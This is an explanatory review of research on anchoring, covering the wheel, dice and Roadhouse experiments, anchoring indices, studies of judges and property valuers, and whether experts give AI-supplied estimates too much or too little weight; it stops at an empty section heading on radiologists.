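# How AI-Supplied Estimates Anchor Experts' Numerical Judgments

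## What anchoring is and how it is measured

Anchoring is the shift of a numerical judgment toward a number the person saw beforehand, called the anchor, by more than the information in that number justifies. Suppose a finance ministry official must estimate the cost of a home-insulation programme. The official reads an AI system's estimate of 1,000 million dollars, works through the surveys and the contractors' prices, and writes down 640 million. Whether this is anchoring depends on what the official would have written without the AI estimate and on how good that estimate is.

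Researchers disagree about which mistake to expect. Some expect the official to move too far, because judges and property valuers in experiments moved toward numbers they should have ignored. Others expect the official to make too little use of a good estimate, because research on advice shows that people tend to cling to their own first opinion. The official may also have done roughly the right thing, since moving toward a well-founded figure often makes a person more accurate. To keep these possibilities separate, this section uses the neutral word "pull" for the measured movement toward a number, whether or not the movement is justified.

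### The wheel experiment and the two-step method

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100, then asked them about quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations (*Judgment under Uncertainty*, 1974). Participants first said whether the wheel's number was higher or lower than the true percentage, then moved up or down from it to reach an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65. The wheel's number carried no information about the United Nations, so the whole difference was due to anchoring. Paying participants for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

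The starting number can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Five seconds allows only a few multiplications from the left, which give a much larger partial result in the descending version. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one. The correct answer is 40,320, so both groups extrapolated far too little from their partial results.

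Most later experiments kept the two steps of the wheel study. *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) illustrates them with the Eiffel Tower. Participants first answer a comparison question, whether the tower is higher or lower than 800 metres, which makes sure they attend to the anchor. They then estimate its height in metres. People given an anchor of 800 metres give higher estimates on average than people given 100.

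The official's situation differs from this set-up in two ways. Nobody asks the official to compare the AI figure with the true cost before estimating, although a careful official may do that unprompted. The AI figure is also offered as a hint about the cost, whereas experimenters usually tell participants that the anchor was chosen at random, to rule out the explanation that people simply took it for a hint.

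### The anchoring index

An effect measured in percentage points of UN membership cannot be compared directly with one measured in metres. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, dealt with this by first asking a calibration group, who saw no anchors, to estimate a set of uncertain quantities. They then placed the low anchor for each question at the 15th percentile of that group's answers and the high anchor at the 85th. Anchors on different questions were therefore about equally extreme, and the researchers could pool the results. The measure that comes out of this kind of design is the anchoring index:

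anchoring index = (average estimate after the high anchor − average estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose one group of officials sees a figure of 200 million and another sees 800 million. The first group's estimates average 350 million and the second's average 590 million. The estimates differ by 240 million and the anchors by 600 million, so the index is 240 ÷ 600 = 0.4. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved one for one with them. The medians from the wheel experiment give an index of 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36.

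The index requires neither a correct answer nor a record of what people would have estimated unaided, so it can be used for questions like the cost of a programme that does not exist yet. It describes only groups, because an official who saw 800 and wrote 590 might have written 590 anyway. Attempts to score individuals have produced unreliable results. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, by Röseler, Weber and colleagues, bases this conclusion on more than 50,000 anchored estimates. A ministry therefore has no dependable way to test which of its analysts are prone to anchoring.

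### Weight on advice

Research on advice uses a different design. A person writes down a first estimate, sees someone else's figure, and then gives a final estimate. The weight on advice is the share of the distance that the person travelled:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the official had written 400 million before opening the AI system's file, then seen 1,000 million and settled on 640 million, the weight would be (640 − 400) ÷ (1,000 − 400), which is again 0.4. Here a weight of 0 means the official ignored the AI figure, and 1 means the official adopted it.

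The two measures are closely related, although they come from separate literatures. Suppose that everyone has an unaided estimate, averaging *u*, and gives the same weight *w* to the number they see. The average final estimate is then (1 − *w*)*u* + *w* × anchor. Subtracting the low-anchor group's average from the high-anchor group's cancels *u* and leaves *w* times the distance between the anchors. Dividing by that distance gives the anchoring index, which therefore equals *w*. In the example with anchors of 200 and 800 million, a weight of 0.4 implies an unaided average of 450 million, which the low anchor reduced by 100 million and the high anchor raised by 140 million. This equality fails if people give less weight to numbers further from their own, or more weight to high numbers than to low ones. The index alone can't show whether high anchors have more effect than low ones, which is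 one reason to include a group that sees no anchor.

Weight on advice also has drawbacks. It is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate and unstable when the two are close. Researchers commonly record a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average slightly. The measure also requires an unaided estimate, which the official in the opening example never made because the AI figure came first. For people in that position, only a comparison between groups can show how much difference the figure made. Asking for a first estimate solves this problem but may change the behaviour under study, since the official would then have their own number to defend.

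### Why 0.4 can be too much or too little

If the 1,000 million was a placeholder that a programmer typed in to test the form, it carries no information about insulation costs. The official should then have stayed at 400 million, and the whole movement of 240 million is an error.

Now suppose the AI system derived its figure from the final costs of many similar programmes, and that it is about as accurate as the official, with errors unrelated to the official's. The estimate with the smallest expected error is then the midpoint, 700 million. An official who stops at 640 million has moved too little. The weight of 0.4 is below the justified weight, which is the weight that minimises expected error given the accuracy and independence of the two sources. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, attribute this sort of shortfall to people being able to inspect their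 own reasons but not their adviser's.

A weight of 0.4 alone therefore doesn't show whether the person judged well. In the classic anchoring experiments, the number came from a random device such as a wheel. The justified weight is therefore zero by design, and any movement toward the number counts as an error. In advice experiments, the number is usually informative, and participants who move less than halfway toward it seem too reluctant to revise their estimates. Much of the disagreement about experts and AI estimates comes from applying one of these benchmarks where the other fits better. An AI estimate is normally a diagnostic anchor, meaning that it carries information about the quantity, but how much it carries varies by system and question.

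### Three accounts of the mechanism

There are rival explanations for why a number from a wheel would shift people's estimates. For AI figures, they have different implications for whether a warning would help and whether an obviously implausible figure would be harmless.

**Insufficient adjustment** is Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation. People start at the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later described this as a loop in which a person checks whether the current value is plausible, shifts it if it is not, and checks again. If the official thinks any cost between 300 and 800 million is plausible, starts at 1,000 million and moves in steps of 50 million, the official will stop at 800 million, the near edge of the plausible range. Starting from 100 million, the same official would stop at 300 million.

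On this account, a warning should help if it makes people keep adjusting past the first acceptable value. How an implausible figure affects the estimate depends on why people stop adjusting. If they stop at the edge of the plausible range, they reach the same 800 million from 5,000 million as from 1,000 million, but in more steps. If they stop because they run out of effort, starting from 5,000 million leaves them with a higher estimate.

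Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, expressed the loop as a formula in which the distance a person moves from the anchor equals the number of steps taken so far times the size of each step. By this formula, people who are cut off early should end up closer to the anchor. Four preregistered studies with a total of 898 participants found no such effect of time. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that gave either half or twice the true length. Estimates after high hints averaged about 1,570 kilometres longer than estimates after low ones, a very large effect. But people with a two-minute limit were no more affected by the hints than people with unlimited time.

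This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. Participants under the time limit worked faster, with a median of 124 seconds against 266 for the others, but they reported no more time pressure. In the two studies with unusual response formats, a visual scale and a rapid choice between two options, anchoring was inconsistent or absent, so there was little anchoring for time pressure to affect. Röseler and colleagues would discard the current version of the model but still consider adjustment the most promising basis for a better one.

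The prediction about warnings also did not hold when Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) repeated three influential studies with 657 participants. Forewarning did not reduce anchoring, whether the experimenter supplied the anchor or participants generated it themselves.

In the **selective accessibility** account, which Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed in the 1990s, the bias arises at the comparison step. To decide whether the programme could cost 1,000 million, the official looks for reasons it might, such as old buildings, scarce installers or a late change in the rules. Those reasons then come to mind more easily when the official makes an estimate. A warning alone should do little, because the same reasons still come to mind. Deliberately looking for reasons the figure might be wrong should help more. The official can reject an absurd figure without this search, so making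 the figure more absurd should not increase its effect on the estimate.

Selective accessibility theory was for years the leading explanation of anchors that experimenters supply. *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory* (Harris, Blower and colleagues, 2019) reports four experiments using a test from the literature that was supposed to detect the theory's distinctive effect, and a fifth using a different method. None of them produced evidence for the theory. Bahník's *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* tested it more directly by having participants name an example from the category they were judging after they answered the comparison question. If the comparison brings matching information to mind, a high anchor should prompt high-valued examples, but Bahník found no such effect. Röseler and colleagues now describe the theory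 as falsified. That may be a little strong, because Harris and colleagues also argue that some of the earlier tests had a shaky theoretical basis, and a flawed test is poor evidence either for or against a theory.

In **scale distortion**, an account proposed by Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon, the anchor changes how large other numbers feel but not what the official believes about the programme. Next to 1,000 million, 400 million looks small, so an official who still thinks the programme is "fairly expensive" gives a higher number to express that. This account fits some odd findings well. For example, people's estimates of a camera's price shift about as much after they compare a number with the price of a GPS device as after they compare it with the price of the camera. If the account is right, warning the official that the AI system is unreliable should not help much, because the distortion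 does not depend on the figure being believed or even plausible. Thinking about another number on the same scale should remove the effect, because that number distorts the scale again.

Bahník tested that last implication on 512 people in Prague. Each of them compared the sizes of thirteen objects, such as the Eiffel Tower, with lengths between 1 and 1,000 metres shown on a display like a slot machine's. They estimated the sizes only after finishing all thirteen comparisons, in the same order, so twelve other questions about metres separated each anchor from its estimate. The original anchor still had a strong effect. Going from the lowest possible anchor to the highest raised the estimate by about 234 metres, an index of roughly 0.23. The previous object's anchor made a difference of 18 metres, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

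Anchoring evidently does not require distortion of the scale. Distortion may still contribute when nothing comes between the anchor and the estimate, and participants could conceivably have remembered each anchor and let it distort the scale again. Bahník points out that the result is consistent with selective accessibility. This is awkward because that account has fared poorly elsewhere.

Two further proposals add to the adjustment account without replacing it. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2019), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, suggest that people adjust too little partly because a large move away from the anchor feels extreme. Lee and Morewedge (2022), in *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects*, propose that anchors have more effect when people have a vaguer sense of the quantity. The range of values that seem plausible widens as quantities get larger, and a wider range lets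 an anchor shift the estimate further. In eleven preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, anchoring effects grew with the size of the quantity being judged, in tasks that included pricing donuts and hotels and estimating numbers of dots. If that carries over to public budgets, a stray figure would do the most harm in estimates for the largest programmes.

### How large the effect is

Researchers disagree about what causes anchoring, but not about whether it occurs. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (Schley and Weingarten, 2026) combined 2,601 effect sizes, 1,280 of them from comparisons of a high anchor with a low one. The average was g = 0.825 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884), where g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within groups. Psychologists usually call an effect of this size large. If answers follow a bell curve with the same spread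 in both groups, it means that the average answer in the high-anchor group is higher than about 80% of answers in the low-anchor group. Publication bias in this literature is extensive, but the effect remained large after the researchers corrected for it.

An effect size of this kind, unlike an anchoring index, depends on how widely estimates vary within each group, so neither measure can be calculated from the other alone. In the example with 200 and 800 million, the two groups' estimates differed by 240 million. If estimates within each group typically spread by 300 million, the effect size is 0.8. If they spread by 120 million, the effect size is 2.0, but the anchoring index is still 0.4.

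Effect sizes and raw gaps also diverge in real replications. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* reports that a 2014 replication of classic factual questions in 36 samples found larger effects than the original study. Yet for the distance from San Francisco to New York, the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor answers was smaller in the replication, at about 1,140 miles compared with 1,400 in the original. This may be partly because the two teams calculated their effect sizes differently. An official worried about a budget needs to know the gap in dollars more than the effect size.

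Effects also vary widely around the average. About 94% of the variation among the results in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error, so 0.825 is a poor forecast for any particular setting. Some of the differences follow a pattern; for example, effects were smaller when the anchor was a random number. But published studies differ in many ways at once, and a meta-analysis can only show which features are correlated with larger effects.

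An earlier version of the manuscript, *50 Years of Anchoring*, therefore paired the meta-analysis with a new preregistered experiment on 1,968 people that compared high anchors with low ones. The experiment is now a separate preprint, *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*. A metastudy deliberately varies many features of an experiment within one project to see how each changes the size of the effect. This one used anchors supplied by the experimenter, the closest laboratory equivalent to a figure from an AI system. The researchers varied how extreme, diagnostic and precise the anchor was, and whether participants learned if the true value was above or below it. They also varied mental load, payment for accuracy, whether participants received a debiasing intervention, and whether a page break separated the anchor from the estimate. In addition, they examined participants' subjective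 knowledge of the topic.

Extremeness and diagnosticity were the features most worth pursuing. Mental load made anchoring stronger, as the adjustment account implies, although Röseler, Bögler and colleagues had found no effect of load in their smaller replications. Overall, the results fitted the adjustment and noise accounts best. They fitted selective accessibility and the attitudinal view less well. On the attitudinal view, people respond to an anchor much as they would to a persuasive message.

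## The view that experts are pulled even by arbitrary numbers

Anchoring effects are smaller on average when the anchor is a random number, but they still occur, and some researchers argue that they occur even in trained professionals. If they are right, an expert who recognises a figure as worthless may still be unable to disregard it. The best-known evidence comes from criminal sentencing. The psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack showed German legal professionals numbers that had no bearing on the case, and their sentences moved toward those numbers. The American law professors Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie and the federal magistrate judge Andrew Wistrich have found similar effects in experiments with hundreds of sitting judges.

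Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, also explain why legal experience might give little protection. They argue that judges, who have no correct sentence or award stored in memory, form a sense of how serious a case is and then turn it into a number. There is no natural rate for converting seriousness into months or pain into dollars, so any nearby number can supply a scale. Experience may sharpen a judge's sense of the case without making the conversion more stable. Two judges who agree about a crime could then give very different sentences because they had seen different numbers.

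### A journalist, a random number and a pair of dice

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reported four studies. The first used the file of a rape case, with statements from the victim, the defendant and witnesses, expert opinions and the relevant parts of the penal code. A journalist asked one group whether the sentence would be higher or lower than one year, and asked the other group the same question about three years. Sentences were 32% longer after the three-year question, according to The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges*. A journalist has no authority to recommend a sentence, but participants could have suspected that the figure came from someone well informed.

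The second study ruled out that explanation by telling participants that the number was random. *Blind or Biased?*, a review of this research (Englich, 2006), describes the participants as practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience, recruited at an educational conference. They read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The file included a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, with a clear statement that the number was randomly generated and reflected no legal expertise. Participants said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then passed sentence as if they were the judge. The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* reports average sentences of about four months after the low demand and six after the high one. The anchoring index is therefore roughly one third,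 close to the 0.36 from the wheel of fortune.

Some participants might not have believed that the number was random, so in the third study participants produced it themselves by throwing dice. The dice were loaded to give a total of three or nine, and participants wrote the total into their questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand. Sentences in the same shoplifting case ranged from one to twelve months on probation and were higher after a nine than after a three. Yet 79% of participants said the number was not relevant to their decision, though the others may have treated it as information.

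In the fourth study, participants thought of incriminating arguments more readily after a high random demand than after a low one. The researchers took this as support for selective accessibility, an explanation that has since done badly in direct tests. The effect on sentences does not depend on that explanation being correct.

The dice study is the most famous of the four and probably the weakest as evidence about judges. Its participants were junior lawyers with some courtroom experience, not sitting judges, although Rachlinski and colleagues call them judges in their summary. Englich's review also uses the word for anyone who played the judge's role. The random-demand study's sample combined sitting judges with prosecutors. Samples in this research have also been small. An earlier study that Englich and Mussweiler published in 2001 tested 19 young trial judges, according to the teaching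 site InThinking. Splitting 19 people into two groups leaves nine or ten in each, so one unusually severe judge could noticeably change a group's average.

The dice study seems to have no published direct replication. Mussweiler and Englich, who co-wrote it, also reported that anchors shown too briefly for people to notice still shifted estimates. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a failed 2021 replication of that result, which comprised two large preregistered attempts. This is only indirect evidence about the dice, which everyone in the study could see, but it is a reason to repeat the dice experiment with more people.

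Rachlinski and colleagues also question the use of dice, which is strange in the middle of a sentencing exercise. It is hard to know what the participants thought the dice were for, and some may have stopped taking the task seriously. Rachlinski and colleagues therefore use numbers in their own experiments that could plausibly come up in a courtroom.

### Experiments with sitting judges

In these experiments, judges at professional conferences read a short hypothetical case and decide on a sentence or an award. Everyone gets the same facts except for one detail. In an early experiment, federal magistrate judges set damages for a badly injured plaintiff. Half of them first had to rule on a frivolous motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Nearly all rejected the motion. They then awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 from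 the judges who had not seen it.

Other judges were influenced by numbers they were legally required to ignore. Judges awarded more after learning that the plaintiff had demanded $10 million in settlement talks, and less after learning of a $175,000 demand, even though they had been reminded that such talks are inadmissible. Bankruptcy judges set a higher interest rate on a trucker's loan if they knew the original rate was 21%, despite a reminder that the Supreme Court had ruled the original rate irrelevant.

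Rachlinski and colleagues concede that these numbers may have carried some information. A high original interest rate could mean the borrower is a poor risk, and a plaintiff who would settle for $175,000 may not be badly hurt. A judge who uses such a number breaks a legal rule but does not necessarily make a worse estimate. For their 2015 paper, they looked for numbers that should give a judge no new information.

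Canadian law caps awards for pain and suffering, and trial judges there know about the cap. Researchers gave 115 of them the case of a software programmer with lasting headaches and neck stiffness after a road accident. The researchers expected awards of $30,000 to $50,000, far below the cap, which was between $332,236 and $367,160 over the years of the study. Half the judges read a reminder of the exact figure. The median award was $85,000 with the reminder and $57,500 without it, so reminding judges of a limit meant to hold awards down appears to have raised them. In New York, 65 newly elected judges read a similar case. Those who learned of a $750,000 cap awarded a median of $250,000, compared with $100,000 for the rest.

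The Canadian result looks less secure when broken down by who mentioned the cap. The researchers changed this from one conference to the next:

| Who mentioned the cap | Median award, no reminder | Median award, reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant | $45,000 | $100,000 |
| Nobody in particular | $55,000 | $60,000 |
| Plaintiff | $87,500 | $97,500 |

Almost all of the effect comes from the version in which the defendant raised the cap. A defendant who brings up a limit of over $300,000 seems to fear an award of that size, and judges may have inferred that the injuries were worse than they looked. Results from these groups of 14 to 19 judges were also noisy. The judges in the middle column saw no reminder, yet their median awards differed by $42,500 between conferences. The New York result avoids the problem of the defendant's motives, because the parties there had agreed that the cap applied.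 But a new judge who had never heard of such a cap might reasonably have taken it as a hint about what these cases are worth.

In an earlier experiment, administrative law judges decided how much to award a woman who had been racially abused at work and then dismissed. Half read that she had seen a similar plaintiff receive $415,300 on a "court TV show", and the other half read the same testimony without the amount. The median award was $50,000 in the first group and $6,250 in the second.

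The 2015 paper tested the same idea on 242 judges in Ohio, using the case of a teacher who had lost his right arm. Depending on the version, the teacher mentioned a television award of $150,000 or $10 million, or gave no amount. The participants read that the judge in the case had ruled the remark irrelevant. Their median awards were $500,000 after the low figure, $750,000 with no figure and $1 million after the high one. The downward effect appeared in both main analyses. The upward effect appeared in the medians but not in two other tests, including one that compared the whole distribution of awards. Awards varied so widely that a difference of $250,000 between medians was not conclusive.

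Rachlinski and colleagues asked American judges to sentence a man who had stabbed another customer to death in a bar. The 71 judges asked for a sentence in years gave an average of 9.7 years, while the 60 asked for one in months gave an average of 66.4 months, or 5.5 years. This supports the idea that judges lack a stable way of converting seriousness into numbers, though it is not anchoring in the strict sense, because the judges saw no anchor. Some jurisdictions use months for minor crimes and years for serious ones, so the judges may have taken the unit as a sign of how grave the offence was. The researchers doubt this, because the whole range of sentences shifted and every judge knows that manslaughter is serious.

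The most convincing anchors in the 2015 paper are the sentences that judges had just given in a previous case, which should have no bearing on what an unrelated defendant deserves for a different crime. Military judges sentenced one defendant for threatening someone with an unloaded gun and another for manslaughter. The manslaughter sentence averaged 8.52 years when it came first and 6.65 years when it followed the lighter case. The sentence for the threat averaged 1.15 years when it came first and 1.61 years when it followed the manslaughter. Judges in Arizona and the Netherlands also gave longer sentences for the minor crime when it came second, but their manslaughter sentences did not change significantly with the order.

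The largest test of a plainly arbitrary number, Rachlinski and Wistrich's *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging* (2026), used a street address, with 563 judges from many jurisdictions. *The Bizarre Effects of Anchoring*, a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes a version with 526 of them. The judges set a fine for a music venue that had broken a noise ordinance in its opening week. The venue was named after its address, as either Roadhouse 58 or Roadhouse 11,866. The median fine was $1,000 for Roadhouse 58 and $1,683 for Roadhouse 11,866, and seven judges fined Roadhouse 11,866 exactly $11,866.

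This experiment avoids several weaknesses of the dice study. The participants were judges, there were hundreds of them, and the number appeared in the case without any odd ritual. The statistical evidence was not strong, with a p-value of 0.04, and the size of the effect depends on the measure. The fine rose by 68%, but that was only $683 for a difference of 11,808 between the two numbers, an index of about 0.06 based on medians. The evidence that a meaningless number can move judges is therefore better than it was in 2006, but it does not show that such a number moves them as far as a credible one would.

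### The legal experiments combined

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies of legal decisions, with 93 effect sizes and 8,549 participants. The average effect was d = 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.73) in experiments that compared people who saw an anchor with a control group who saw none. It was 0.91 (0.69 to 1.12) in experiments that had no control group and compared high anchors with low ones. The second kind of experiment would be expected to show a larger effect because it counts the upward and downward pulls together.

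If awards followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.58 would put the average person who saw a high anchor above about 72% of those who saw none. The high-versus-low figure is close to the 0.825 for anchoring research in general, so legal decisions do not seem unusually resistant to anchoring. However, the analysis found signs of publication bias, so the true averages may be lower. The studies also include laypeople acting as jurors and many anchors that carry information, such as the sum a plaintiff asks for, so the averages do not measure the effect of a random number on a judge.

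### Property valuers

Prison sentences may be easy to sway because they have no correct value that anyone can check. Property is a harder test for the view, because valuers can compare their estimates with sale prices. In the classic study, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) asked real estate agents to estimate a home's value and arbitrarily varied its listing price. The listing price strongly affected the agents' estimates. The agents denied relying on it, just as most participants in the dice study called the number irrelevant. The agents' denial suggests that experts' own accounts are a poor guide to whether a figure influenced them.

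Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026), in *The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions*, ran a similar test in Poland with 170 property professionals, 45% of them licensed valuers. The researchers first asked five experts to value a flat from a short description with no anchor. Their valuations averaged 217,000 zlotys, with a standard deviation of about 13,000. The researchers then set anchors six standard deviations below and above that average, at 139,000 and 295,000. The respondents read the same description with one added sentence that gave one of these anchors as the "proposed property price". Those who saw the low price valued the flat at 195,882 zlotys on average, and those who saw the high price valued it at 267,508. The difference between these averages was 71,626 zlotys, which is 46% of the 156,000 difference between the anchors, so the anchoring index was 46%.

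That is a substantial effect in people who value or sell property for a living. However, unlike with a random number, respondents could reasonably assume that whoever proposed the price knew something about the flat, especially as the description gave no location and they couldn't make their usual comparison with nearby sales. The 46% therefore reflects both anchoring and sensible use of what looked like evidence. The groups also differed somewhat, with licensed valuers making up 54% of those who saw the high price and 38% of those who saw the low one.

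The index also doesn't show that the two groups' averages were unequally far from the five experts' figure. The average was about 50,500 zlotys above that figure in the group that saw the high price and 21,100 below it in the group that saw the low price. If everyone had given the anchor a weight of 0.46, the respondents' average without a price would be about 244,000 zlotys. Either these professionals would have valued the flat well above the five experts' figure, or the high price had more effect than the low one. A third group that saw no price would have shown which explanation was right.

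### Evidence from real decisions

All of these experiments used written cases with nothing at stake. Judges in a real courtroom have more information, since they hear witnesses and arguments, and they may try harder because their decisions affect real people.

Srinivasan (2023), in *Judicial Scarring*, examined 117,915 felony sentences from Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. In the ten days after sentencing someone for first-degree murder, judges gave other defendants sentences 97 days longer (13% of the average) than judges in the same courthouse who had not recently sentenced a murderer. This resembles the order effect among the military judges. However, the increase was about twice as large for defendants who resembled the murderer in race or severity of charge. Anchoring on a large number would not obviously produce that difference, but a strong reaction to the murder might.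 Srinivasan considers the finding consistent with anchoring but does not rule out other explanations.

Rachlinski and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts that comes closer to the problem of a faulty estimate. Officials had filled in many sentencing worksheets incorrectly, and the erroneous recommendations influenced the sentences judges imposed. Like an expert whose AI system has made an undetected mistake, these judges had no reason to think the figure was wrong.

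The evidence on American mortgage appraisals is mixed. When someone buys a home, the appraiser normally sees the agreed price, and over 90% of appraisals come out at or above it. *AVM versus Appraisal-Based Underwriting in Refinance Mortgages* (Krivorotov and Lacour-Little, 2020) studied refinancing, where there is no sale. The loan application contains an estimate of the home's value from the owner and the loan officer, but nobody is supposed to show it to the appraiser. Among 9 million refinance appraisals from 2013 to 2017, about 7% matched that estimate exactly, more than coincidence or rounding could explain, and the matches were concentrated among certain appraisers. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little describe this as limited anchoring, and they found that it did little to make the appraisals less useful for identifying risky loans.

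The 7% doesn't show that professional appraisers resist anchors, because most of them presumably never saw the owner's estimate. Counting exact matches also misses appraisers who moved only partway toward a figure. An appraiser who does match the owner's estimate to the dollar may want to please the lender rather than being anchored. The same motive could explain many of the purchase appraisals, and an agreed price is also good evidence of what a home is worth. The contrast between the two kinds of loan mainly suggests that keeping a figure from experts limits its influence.

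### From dice to AI estimates

This view seems to extend easily to AI. If experts move toward a number they know is random, they should move at least as far toward one from a system they have reason to believe. Distrusting the system would not fully protect them, because experts were swayed even by dice rolls they did not trust. In related experiments, Englich and her colleagues found that experienced judges moved toward a sentence proposed by a first-year computer science student, so a source evidently does not need legal authority to influence them.

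The argument depends on several premises, and the evidence for them is uneven. One is that the effect of seeing a number and the effect of believing it add together, which may not be true. An official who takes an AI system's cost estimate seriously may check its assumptions and find reasons to reject it, but a dice roll has no assumptions to check. The smaller average effects of random anchors favour the argument, as does preliminary evidence from Bystranowski and colleagues that an anchor's relevance matters. Neither body of evidence involved AI systems.

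The argument also assumes that forecasts and valuations behave like prison sentences. Rachlinski and colleagues say sentences are unstable because there is no natural way to convert seriousness into months. An official estimating the cost of a home-insulation programme has contractors' prices and the bills from earlier programmes, and so can calculate much of the answer. The Polish valuers were anchored even though they work with market prices, so such work does not make professionals immune, but they had little market information and their anchor was more believable than a dice roll.

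There is fairly good evidence that a number can influence experts even when they do not have to compare anything with it. Judges' decisions moved after they read about damage caps, television awards and Roadhouse 11,866, though no comparison was required. In the random-demand study, by contrast, participants had to say whether the demand was too high or too low before they passed sentence. This difference could matter for AI estimates, which may sit in a file that an official only skims.

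Even if all of these premises hold, they establish only that an AI estimate will pull experts, not that it will pull them too far. Any movement toward a number rolled on dice is an error, but an AI estimate usually deserves some weight. The judges and prosecutors moved one third of the way toward the random demand. An official who moved that far toward an AI estimate that was as accurate as their own and independent of it would have moved too little.

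## The view that experts give AI estimates too little weight

The opposite worry is that experts stick too closely to their own figures when they are given a better one. This worry predates modern AI. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that statistical formulas predicted better than human experts, and experts who heard about such results were sceptical. People who hold this view accept that numbers influence professionals, but they think experts usually adjust too little, so an organisation that buys an accurate AI system and leaves the final figure to its experts will lose much of the system's accuracy.

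The argument starts from research on ordinary advice, where the justified weight on one randomly chosen person's estimate is generally about 0.5. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) puts the weight people usually give such advice at only 0.30 to 0.35. Expertise could widen this gap, since experts have more reasons for their own figure and more confidence in it. An AI estimate may also draw on far more data than one person's opinion, in which case the justified weight is well above 0.5.

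An expert might discount an AI estimate because it comes from a machine, or because they discount any estimate that isn't their own. Distrust of machines might fade as AI systems build up a good record, but an expert who discounts everyone else's estimates would probably keep discounting the AI's for longer.

### Professional forecasters and an algorithm

Logg and colleagues found that laypeople gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm than to advice they believed came from people. In one experiment, 202 people guessed how heavy a man in a photograph was, saw an estimate of 163 pounds and guessed again. Those who believed that an algorithm had produced the estimate gave it an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those who believed it was other people's average guess. Similar gaps appeared when people forecast the chart positions of songs and predicted whom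 a stranger would find attractive. The team also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

People can prefer algorithms and still give them too little weight. In another experiment, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm's advice was based on the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. The justified weights were about 0.5 and close to 1, respectively, so participants underweighted the algorithm's advice by more.

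The most important experiment for this view compared 301 laypeople with 70 national security professionals, most of them US government employees or contractors. Everyone answered four questions, three of them forecasts, then saw advice and answered again. For the forecasts, the advice was the average from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting tournament. Some participants read that it came from the tournament's forecasters, and others that it came from an algorithm.

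| Question | Advice | Outcome | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| How heavy is the man in the photograph? | 163 pounds | 164 pounds | not applicable |
| Will Tesla deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016? | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.08 |
| Will a North American country, the EU or an EU member impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016? | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
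| Will the United Kingdom formally start leaving the EU before July 2017? | 54% | Yes, in March | 0.42 |

The Brier score measures the error in a probability forecast. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.5.

The professionals gave advice less weight than the laypeople did (d = 0.60). Laypeople gave the advice more weight when it was attributed to an algorithm. The professionals discounted it heavily whether it was attributed to an algorithm or to people, with weights below the usual 0.30. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice was attributed to people, but the laypeople's were more accurate when it was attributed to an algorithm.

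The evidence that the professionals were reluctant to use the advice is stronger than the evidence about how much accuracy they lost as a result. Accuracy was measured on only three events, and the advice about them had an average Brier score of 0.68, worse than answering 50% every time. The sanctions came in the last days of the year, and if they had come three days later, that average would have been 0.18. Three events are too few to show how much accuracy professionals usually lose by ignoring advice.

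The professionals also differed from the laypeople in ways other than expertise. They were older on average, and all but three were men. They made forecasts at work more often, but their average frequency was only 3.7 on a scale from 1 ("barely ever") to 7 ("multiple times a day"). Their jobs presumably gave them no special insight into Tesla's deliveries or a stranger's weight.

The study also predates language models that can produce a forecast on request. Its "algorithm" was an average of human forecasts, and participants learned almost nothing about how it worked. Professionals who now use AI every day have seen it succeed and fail, and may give its estimates more or less weight than the participants did. Earlier experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people became less willing to choose an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

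### Radiologists and AI probabilities

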